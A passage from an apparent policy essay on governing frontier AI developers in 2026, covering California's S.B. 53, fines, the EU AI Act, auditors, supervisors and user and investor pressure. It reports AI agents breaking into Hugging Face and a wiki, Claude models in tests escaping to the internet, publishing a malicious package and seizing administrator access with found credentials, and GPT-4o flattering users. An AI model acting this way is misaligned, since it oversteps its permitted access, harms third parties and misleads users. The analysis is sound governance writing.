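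Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that this law also has a 72-hour deadline. CSIS observes that, across the states, the heaviest proposals failed, while those that resembled what companies already did became law.

### An incident that nobody had to report

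S.B. 53 had been in force for about half a year when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The law did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

Three of the statute's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights, death or injury after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if this shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. So a near miss,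 which is the most useful warning because there is still time to act on it, will usually go unreported.

S.B. 1047 would have done better here. It would have required a report when a model acted without a user's request or when important controls failed, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That describes the OpenAI incident fairly well, although the company could have argued about how much the risk had increased. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have accepted S.B. 1047.

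S.B. 1047's limit on use would not have stopped the incident, because it exempted training and reasonable evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing. The duties that applied before training, such as taking reasonable security measures, might still have led to better containment.

Even when an incident is reportable in California, the public may hear little about it. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. There is a good reason for this secrecy, since a detailed report could show an attacker how to repeat the incident. The office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, but S.B. 53 gives it no power to order a developer to fix what went wrong.

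OpenAI had opposed S.B. 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August, after the breach, it asked California to amend the act "to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Publicity evidently had some effect on what OpenAI was willing to support, though supporting an amendment is much easier for a company than obeying one.

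### Enforcement and the size of the fines

The first public accusation under S.B. 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". The two sides disagreed partly about what OpenAI's framework meant, and the group argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a very low floor, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

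Disclosure worked up to the point of the accusation. OpenAI had published a framework, and an outsider read it closely enough to find a possible breach. But only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. When asked about the case, the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

In February Attorney General Rob Bonta described a new AI oversight programme that would add to his office's in-house expertise, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He later opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO story, lists consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law as the rules Bonta is watching. It also cites a binding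 agreement from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety. California's older laws and this negotiated agreement may therefore give Bonta more grounds to act than the state's AI safety law does.

The fines under that law are tiny compared with the revenue of the companies it covers. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. A company with half that revenue takes in about $137 million a day.

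| Law | Maximum fine for such a company | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| S.B. 53 | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| RAISE as amended, repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| RAISE as first passed, repeat violation | $30 million | 5 hours |
| S.B. 1047, repeat violation, $1 billion training run | $300 million | 2 days |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

These maximums apply to each violation, so a developer that missed a report, misled the public and broke its framework could face several fines in California. S.B. 1047 tied its penalty to the cost of the computing used in training, but this larger penalty applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. No developer would change its release date to avoid a fine equal to 11 minutes of revenue. If S.B. 53 changes conduct, it will be because executives dislike being caught breaking the law, or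 fear what customers, courts and legislators will do next.

### Europe's stronger version

The EU's AI Act combines disclosure with a duty to reduce risk. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, try to make them misbehave in tests, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. CSIS finds that the EU regime covers more models than any US state law and a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

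Incident reports go to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the code of practice that most leading developers have signed, the deadline depends on severity, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Much of the other documentation also goes to the office rather than the public. This makes the system less transparent than California's in some ways, but the office has expert staff and legal powers. The Commission can demand more documents, test a model itself, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

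The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The EU law is much better designed than California's to make a developer respond. But by December 2026 the Commission had held its power to fine for only four months, so it is too early to tell whether it will use its powers against a company that resists. Once the Commission can order a model off the market, the developer faces a limit as well as disclosure requirements.

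### What employees may reveal

Companies can report only the problems they notice, and they have reasons not to look too closely. Employees can report problems the company has missed, if they can do so without losing their jobs. S.B. 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

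The protection is strong but covers only the few employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who maintains the training computers and sees an agent escape its restrictions would probably not qualify. S.B. 1047 would have covered employees in general, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blames late amendments for narrowing the group. A companion article, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), attributes the wider weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

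"Illusion" slightly overstates the problem, because S.B. 53 preserves an older California law that protects all employees who report violations of the law. The engineer could therefore still report that a developer had broken its framework. The gap is in protection for reporting dangers that involve no violation, which will include many of the most worrying things an employee might see because S.B. 53 forbids so little. S.B. 1047 would have let employees report an unreasonable risk "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law".

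S.B. 53 also protects only reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. An employee who went public as Jacob Coxon did, without resigning first, could not rely on it.

### How much developers publish

Developers were becoming less open before S.B. 53 took effect. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by a Stanford-led team, scored companies out of 100 on what they disclosed about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the fall reflects new, harder questions and the addition of less open companies, so it overstates how much any one developer changed.

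The members of the Frontier Model Forum that the index covered scored in the middle, according to the index because they want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one. Public rankings may therefore push the worst performers to improve without giving the leaders a reason to do more. The scores also measure openness, not safety, and a company with less dangerous models has less to hide.

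Companies are especially secretive about their training data, and the law is unsettled on how much a state can make them disclose. A separate California law requires generative AI developers to describe their training data. xAI sued to block it in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

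### When one disclosure leads to another

The best example from 2026 of disclosure changing a frontier developer's conduct is Anthropic's response to a rival's disclosure. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had breached its systems, and OpenAI acknowledged its models' part in the breach days later, according to KQED. That prompted Anthropic to search test transcripts it already had.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed the four break-ins by Claude models, all of which happened during cybersecurity tests. Its account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. In one case a model put a malicious package into a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their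 surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did.

All four steps of the chain worked quickly here. Anthropic understood OpenAI's disclosure better than almost any member of the public could, had the records to check, and had an obvious reason to check them. Without a deliberate search, a handful of intrusions among 141,000 transcripts would have been very easy to miss. Customers and regulators then learned about faults in the models that they could not have discovered themselves.

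This was a response to news a victim had already begun to make public. OpenAI had kept quiet about its agents' earlier takeover of the German programming wiki, so that incident gave Anthropic no reason to search.

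## Auditors, embedded evaluators and supervisors

Anthropic found its models' break-ins because a rival's accident prompted it to look, and it decided what to search for and what to publish. In banking and aviation, the law also requires checks by outsiders. How much these outsiders achieve depends on who pays them, what they may see, whom they may tell and what they can stop.

An external auditor checks a company against a standard and reports the result. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access much like an employee's, but has no power to stop its work. A supervisor has access, independent funding and the power to order a halt. The table compares the auditors that six companies promised the White House they would hire, the bank supervisors whom Amodei cites as a precedent, and the evaluators now inside Anthropic. Most of the Anthropic evaluators come from METR, a nonprofit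 in Berkeley that tests frontier models.

| | Auditors under the White House accord | METR's evaluators at Anthropic | Bank supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | The company | Mostly METR's donors | The state, or a levy on banks |
| **What they see** | Not yet specified | Internal tools, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Almost anything they ask for |
| **Whom they tell** | Not yet specified | The public, after Anthropic's redactions | The regulator |
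| **What they can stop** | Nothing | Nothing | A product, a dividend or, in the end, the whole bank |

Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison with bank supervision makes Anthropic's plan look stronger than it is. In their view, an evaluator who works inside the company and has a right to publish is still an auditor. A bank, by contrast, cannot stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, in steps everyone knows in advance. If the bank still resists, the supervisor can freeze a product or make the bank raise more capital.

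### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI business. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers of protection in the accord: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary but leaves room for federal legislation later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed it up as telling the companies to press ahead and "police yourselves".

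It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the timetable they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

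The controls respond to incidents like the Hugging Face breach. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said companies should monitor their models "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

A company that misses these dates faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December and still be on time. The timetable still improves on the White House commitments of 2023, because on 1 January anyone can ask each company for its auditor's name. The companies may also suspect that the administration might informally punish a signatory that embarrasses it, since in June it used export controls against Anthropic with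 little warning. But an accord that relies on that suspicion gives companies a reason to please the White House, which may or may not make their models safer.

### What the evaluators at Anthropic received

OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators in September, but the clearest evidence that either company has kept its promise comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that within five weeks of making the promise, the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic also engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and began early discussions with Hugging Face.

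Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto evaluators' findings, but it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance, and it decides what falls within them. Nolan's September report that evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control suggested more freedom than these terms allow.

METR published its first results under these terms on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, especially for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down, but outsiders cannot check whether it applies to each redaction.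 METR did keep the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

The access revealed a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it had written privately. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. The company thought a figure above two was plausible, though it considered its estimate more likely too high than too low. The public wording was accurate but left out how close the estimate was to two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

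In another, more important public disagreement with Anthropic, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader could not have reached that judgement from the public report alone. But the disagreement did not oblige anyone to act, because Anthropic can keep its own view after METR publishes a different one.

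In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The November reports count somewhat against the charge that METR is too close to AI companies, since METR published an unwelcome view. But they don't show whether Anthropic would revoke METR's authority, and nobody will know how independent the arrangement is until a finding threatens to delay a valuable release.

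Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Amodei's November essay includes embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation. Such legislation would bind competitors and make it harder for Anthropic to change its mind.

### Factories that stopped choosing their auditors

The accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how this affects audits, and it is the best evidence available. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

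Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid an auditor, who measured its emissions and sent a report to the state's pollution control board. An auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client to a more lenient auditor.

The economists worked with the board on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. At about half of them, picked at random, they changed how audits worked. They assigned auditors at random instead of letting factories choose, paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers later repeat the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors whose readings had proved accurate earned more. The remaining factories kept the existing audit system.

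The economists also sent engineers to take their own readings at both groups of factories. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of the factories still under the old system were breaking the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 per cent were. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, low enough for a factory to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Some auditors worked under both the old and the new rules and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from choosing auditors who were more honest. Factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

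The economists made all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from the pay or the repeat measurements. Its main result is still very strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients can mislead a regulator for years, and that a fairly cheap reform can largely fix this. In 2015 the board began assigning auditors at random throughout the state.

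The auditors in Gujarat had no enforcement powers. They reported to a board that could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, and that used these powers mainly against extreme polluters. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a parallel experiment by the same economists, over the same period, in which the board inspected a random group of factories about twice as often. Inspectors found more violations, but average pollution hardly fell, because most of the extra violations were too minor for the board to punish. Better information reduced pollution when factories had reason to fear that the board would act on it.

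Under the accord, the six companies will be in the position of Gujarat's unreformed factories, except that no regulatory board will receive the auditor's report. Their auditors may be more careful, because a disaster at a client would bring them wide publicity. But the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's false accounts even though it had a famous name to protect.

Company-paid audits can work if someone inspects the auditors. After Enron, Congress created a board to inspect the accounting firms that audit listed companies. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with those whose governments kept it out. The auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive. A similar board could inspect AI auditors without changing who pays them.

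In Gujarat, a second engineer could put a probe in the same chimney, but it is less certain that an inspector could repeat an AI audit. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told a conference in October that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights. Results also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Randomly assigning auditors would also be of limited use while only a handful of organisations can audit AI systems.

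### Why a warning needs a threat behind it

Most regulators spend far more time persuading companies than punishing them. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explain when this works, using a pyramid of responses: persuasion at the wide base, then a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, a suspended licence and finally a revoked one. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company resists and comes back down when it cooperates. Companies that mean well get help instead of fines, and the regulator saves its effort for the others.

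A company will listen to a mild warning only if it expects something worse to follow. Suppose a developer could save $3 billion by ignoring a warning about poor containment. If it ignores the warning, there is a 50 per cent chance that the supervisor orders a fix. If it also defies the order, there is an 80 per cent chance of a halt that would cost it $10 billion. The expected cost of ignoring the warning is 0.5 × 0.8 × $10 billion, or $4 billion, so the developer complies and the supervisor never has to order a halt. Now suppose the developer learns that the supervisor would go through with a halt only 10 per cent of the time. The expected cost drops to $0.5 billion, which is less than the $3 billion saving, so the developer ignores the same warning.

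The most severe sanction is often the least believable, because using it hurts too many people. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want several intermediate sanctions. In the example, the supervisor would impose a $4 billion fine nine times out of ten. The expected cost of $3.6 billion is enough to make the developer comply, although the fine is much smaller than the cost of a halt.

A regulator's warnings can go unheeded, as they did at Credit Suisse. Between 2018 and 2022 the Swiss regulator, FINMA, carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high or critical risk. It also reprimanded the bank, brought formal proceedings and ordered changes, according to its December 2023 report, but the scandals and losses continued. In March 2023 depositors fled and its rival UBS bought Credit Suisse over a weekend, with the Swiss state guaranteeing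 part of the risk.

FINMA never used its strongest powers, and Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that a supervisor has to use the powers it has. This is right, but FINMA's powers were awkward. It could write letters and order improvements, and it could in principle take away the licence of one of the world's most important banks, at great cost to the Swiss economy. It could not impose a fine, and afterwards it asked for that power and for rules that would hold individual managers responsible for particular decisions.

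A frontier developer could become just as hard to shut down, because hospitals and armies increasingly depend on its models and its investors include many people's pension funds. A supervisor that could only close the whole company would probably never do so. A threat to stop one training run or hold back one model for a month would be much more believable.

### When the manufacturer does the checking

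Regulators also weaken themselves by delegating checks to the companies they regulate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised employees of aircraft makers to certify parts of their employers' designs on its behalf. In 2019 the agency's acting head told Congress that taking all the work back would require roughly 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion.

Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who set pilot training requirements did not learn of the change. The software contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 that killed a total of 346 people. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials about the change.

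A House committee's 2020 report on the aircraft cites an internal survey of Boeing employees who did certification work, in which 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure. These employees formally worked for the government, but Boeing controlled their careers. In the terms of the table above, they had excellent access and formal authority, but they were paid by the company whose work they were checking.

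Delegation explains only part of the failure, because the FAA also failed at work it did itself. After the crash in Indonesia, its analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it was not fixed. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only after the crash in Ethiopia, when most other countries had already done so. A supervisor inside Boeing who had the same evidence and was just as reluctant to act would have made little difference.

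California's law on frontier AI delegates even more than the FAA did. No official has to approve a developer's safety framework or tests, whereas an aircraft maker at least had to meet standards that others had written.

### Supervising companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues that rules and supervision should apply to companies, not individual models. The two agree on this even though Ball would shield certified developers from some lawsuits and Ramakrishnan defends negligence claims against them.

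Most current rules take effect when a model's training passes a threshold of computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a poor measure of danger that soon becomes outdated, because developers can now make a model much more capable by letting it reason for longer after training. Such a rule can also burden a small developer that trains a single large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate a company once its yearly spending on AI research and development passed a high level, such as $1 billion.

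Their stronger argument is that many of the dangers come from how a company behaves more than from any particular model. A developer might guard its weights badly, ignore its researchers' warnings or lose control of agents it uses only internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during training and testing, so a rule that applied only at a model's release would have come too late. A supervisor who follows one company for years can also notice a pattern, such as the same containment fault in three successive projects.

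Spending is an imperfect measure too, since a company could cheaply copy a dangerous model that someone else had paid to develop. The proposal is also clearer about which companies to supervise than about who should supervise them. A supervisor responsible for five or six very rich companies would see the same people every week and depend on them for most of its information.

Ball answered the second question in April 2025 with the proposal for competing private certifiers under a government commission. It deals fairly well with expertise, because private bodies can pay what engineers earn elsewhere. But developers would choose their certifier, which is what ruined the audits in Gujarat. The commission could instead assign certifiers itself, pay them from a common fund and repeat a sample of their tests, a small change that would help a great deal.

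The proposal in *Who Can Say No?* gives an outsider much more power. Rosenbacke and colleagues would put a team inside each frontier developer and pay it from a fund to which all the developers contribute. The team would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. It could halt three kinds of action:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
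- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment.

The person with the power to order an emergency stop would not report to the chief executive, and the developer could not dismiss them. A stop would be short unless the independent body extended it, and the developer would have the right to a fast appeal. These limits make the power easier to accept. They also make it more credible, because each stop would do the company fairly little harm.

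Developers could start the scheme by signing a contract, without legislation. One precedent is the clearing house that New York's banks ran before the United States had a central bank. It examined members when rumours spread and could suspend or expel them. But expulsion hurt a bank because it relied on the other members to settle its payments every day, and an AI developer doesn't depend on its rivals in that way.

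Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a contract also binds a developer least when the stakes are highest. A company facing a halt to years of work could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad. The researchers regard a statute as necessary in the end, and would have investors and cloud providers insist on supervision until then. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. The proposal for a halt does not depend on those tools, but nobody has tried it at a frontier developer.

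The power to halt a training run or a release limits what a developer may build, case by case, no matter who holds it. A supervisor who never uses this power still influences the developer, because the developer expects to have to answer for its actions, but the developer cannot simply pay for the harm and go ahead.

### Capture and expertise

Economists call a regulator captured when it serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gives the usual explanation. A few companies each have much to gain or lose from a regulator's decisions, while each member of the public has only a little at stake, so the companies try much harder to influence those decisions. They seldom need bribery, because officials may hope for a job in the industry or come to see things as the people around them do.

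Working inside the company makes it harder for evaluators to stay independent. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim found that they were too deferential to the banks, and one supervisor told him that capture had set in within three weeks on the job. METR's staff have desks and company equipment at Anthropic, and many already knew its researchers.

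Imperfect supervisors can still do a lot of good. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared similar banks that got different amounts of attention from Federal Reserve supervisors. The amounts differed because supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in their district, and a bank that ranks among the largest in one district might not in another. The banks with more attention held less risky loans and had steadier results, but grew just as fast and were just as profitable. These supervisors had legal powers, so the study supports supervision more than it supports evaluation.

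To counter regulatory capture, Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting a public-interest group see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations and go to court if the regulator does nothing. For frontier AI, such a group might read METR's unredacted reports under a duty of confidence and tell the public whether the redactions were justified. The drawback is that Anthropic would have to trust more people with secrets that rivals and foreign governments want.

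Politicians can compromise a supervisor too. The US government's AI testers work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that in November the Associated Press found that CAISSI officials had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office, a request that raised concerns about their independence. Closer contact might give the testers more influence, since a company is more likely to fix a fault that the president's staff know about. But the White House also wants American companies to stay ahead and has signed an accord with them, so it has reasons to prefer good news. Any pressure would be hard to detect, because an informal arrangement need not leave a record of what the White House asked for.

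Expertise and independence are hard to combine, because the people best able to judge a frontier model have often worked for a developer or could soon be earning far more at one. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a waiting period before anyone moves between the supervisor's team and a developer's payroll. A long wait would keep out people who hope to be hired by the company they are checking, but also much of the small group who understand its models. Their other rule has a smaller drawback. The supervisor would have to record each decision not to act, with reasons, and someone else would review it. Under that rule, FINMA would have had to explain year after year why 382 points for action had not led to anything stronger.

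## Pressure from users, investors and voters

Users, investors and voters can put pressure on a developer without holding any official post. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when a company or a state gets worse, people can leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). When customers leave, managers learn that something is wrong but not necessarily what. Managers can learn what the problem is from complaints, but they can ignore complaints more easily if the people making them have nowhere else to go.

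| | Exit | Voice | What they can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Users** | Cancel or switch to a rival | Complaints and bad publicity | Faults in the answers they get |
| **Investors** | Sell their shares | Votes, questions to managers, lawsuits over misleading statements | Accounts and published risks |
| **Voters** | Move away, at great cost | Elections, petitions and local ballots | News, and effects on their own area |
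| **People who don't use AI** | None | The same as other voters | Mostly harm that has already happened |

Users readily notice faults that turn up in ordinary use, but they cannot notice a rare catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping to cause a disaster. There is a 99.7 per cent chance that nothing will happen in the first three years, in which case its users will have the same experience as users of a perfectly safe model. If the dangerous model is also a little cheaper or more capable, customers will reward its developer by choosing it over the safe one.

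### The flattering chatbot

User pressure worked well in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that on 25 April the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it too eager to please. The chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Users posted examples online, and AI experts and former executives joined in. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

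Users could recognise the fault without technical knowledge and prove it with a screenshot. It also showed up quickly, because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If only one in a million had posted an example, there would have been 500 examples. OpenAI could easily reverse the change because it still had the previous version and ran the model on its own servers. It could not have recalled the model if it had published the weights.

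However, users had also helped to cause the fault. OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers thought the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it. People whose delusions a chatbot supports may also be the least likely to complain about it. User pressure moves a product towards what users like, which is only sometimes safer. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many subscribers protested that it restored the older model within a week.

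### The ChatGPT boycott of 2026

In early 2026, many users boycotted OpenAI in a campaign called QuitGPT. Its organisers claimed more than 700,000 participants by 19 February, according to Financial News (2026). They wanted OpenAI's leaders to stop funding President Trump, the Republican Party and the technology industry's super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums.

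The campaign to boycott ChatGPT grew after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the talks breaking down, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the contract contained technical safeguards against abuse, but many people did not believe him. About 2.5 million people pledged to leave ChatGPT, by the campaign's own count, and Claude overtook it in Apple's US App Store, according to Outlook Business' *‘Cancel ChatGPT’ Movement* (2026).

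The number of pledges doesn't show how many people cancelled, so the effect on revenue has to be estimated. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* supposes that 10 million users left. If they were as likely to pay as other users, about 500,000 would have been subscribers, and OpenAI would have lost about $10 million a month. Over a year, that is 0.4 per cent of the roughly $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026. Boycotters may be more likely than other users to pay. But even if all 2.5 million who pledged had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, the loss would have been 2 per cent.

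Most users pay nothing, and losing them might save OpenAI money. A commenter on the forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* points out that a free user who leaves stops using OpenAI's computing power. Their leaving would then hurt the company only if falling user numbers worried its investors.

The boycott does not seem to have achieved its original aim either. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was still among the biggest donors to Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network.

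The clearer effect was on Anthropic, which gained users by keeping a limit. *The Cancel ChatGPT Movement*, a blog post by the marketing firm PushLeads, puts Claude's downloads on 28 February at 503,424. But Anthropic lost a much larger customer for the same reason. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Trump said in February he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Customers who leave a developer can therefore punish caution as well as reward it, depending on who they are.

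Model quality probably mattered more than either protest. By the third quarter Anthropic was struggling relative to OpenAI, partly because people disliked several of its new models, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### What investors learned from Anthropic's listing

Investors get information that users do not. A company selling shares to the US public must publish a prospectus describing the main risks, and buyers can sue if the prospectus misleads them about anything important. This gives the company's lawyers good reason to mention everything that might go wrong.

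Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, with more than 90 pages of risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) highlights warnings that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the company's models may improve faster than its safety measures. The prospectus also describes break-ins by Claude models during testing. In one, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Nolan adds a warning that Anthropic could lose sight of some of its own operations as its models write more of its code and do more of its safety research. Anthropic also concedes in the prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

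These are all risks to Anthropic. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus counts a harm only where it might hurt shareholders. For example, the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and does not mention the loss of skills that can follow.

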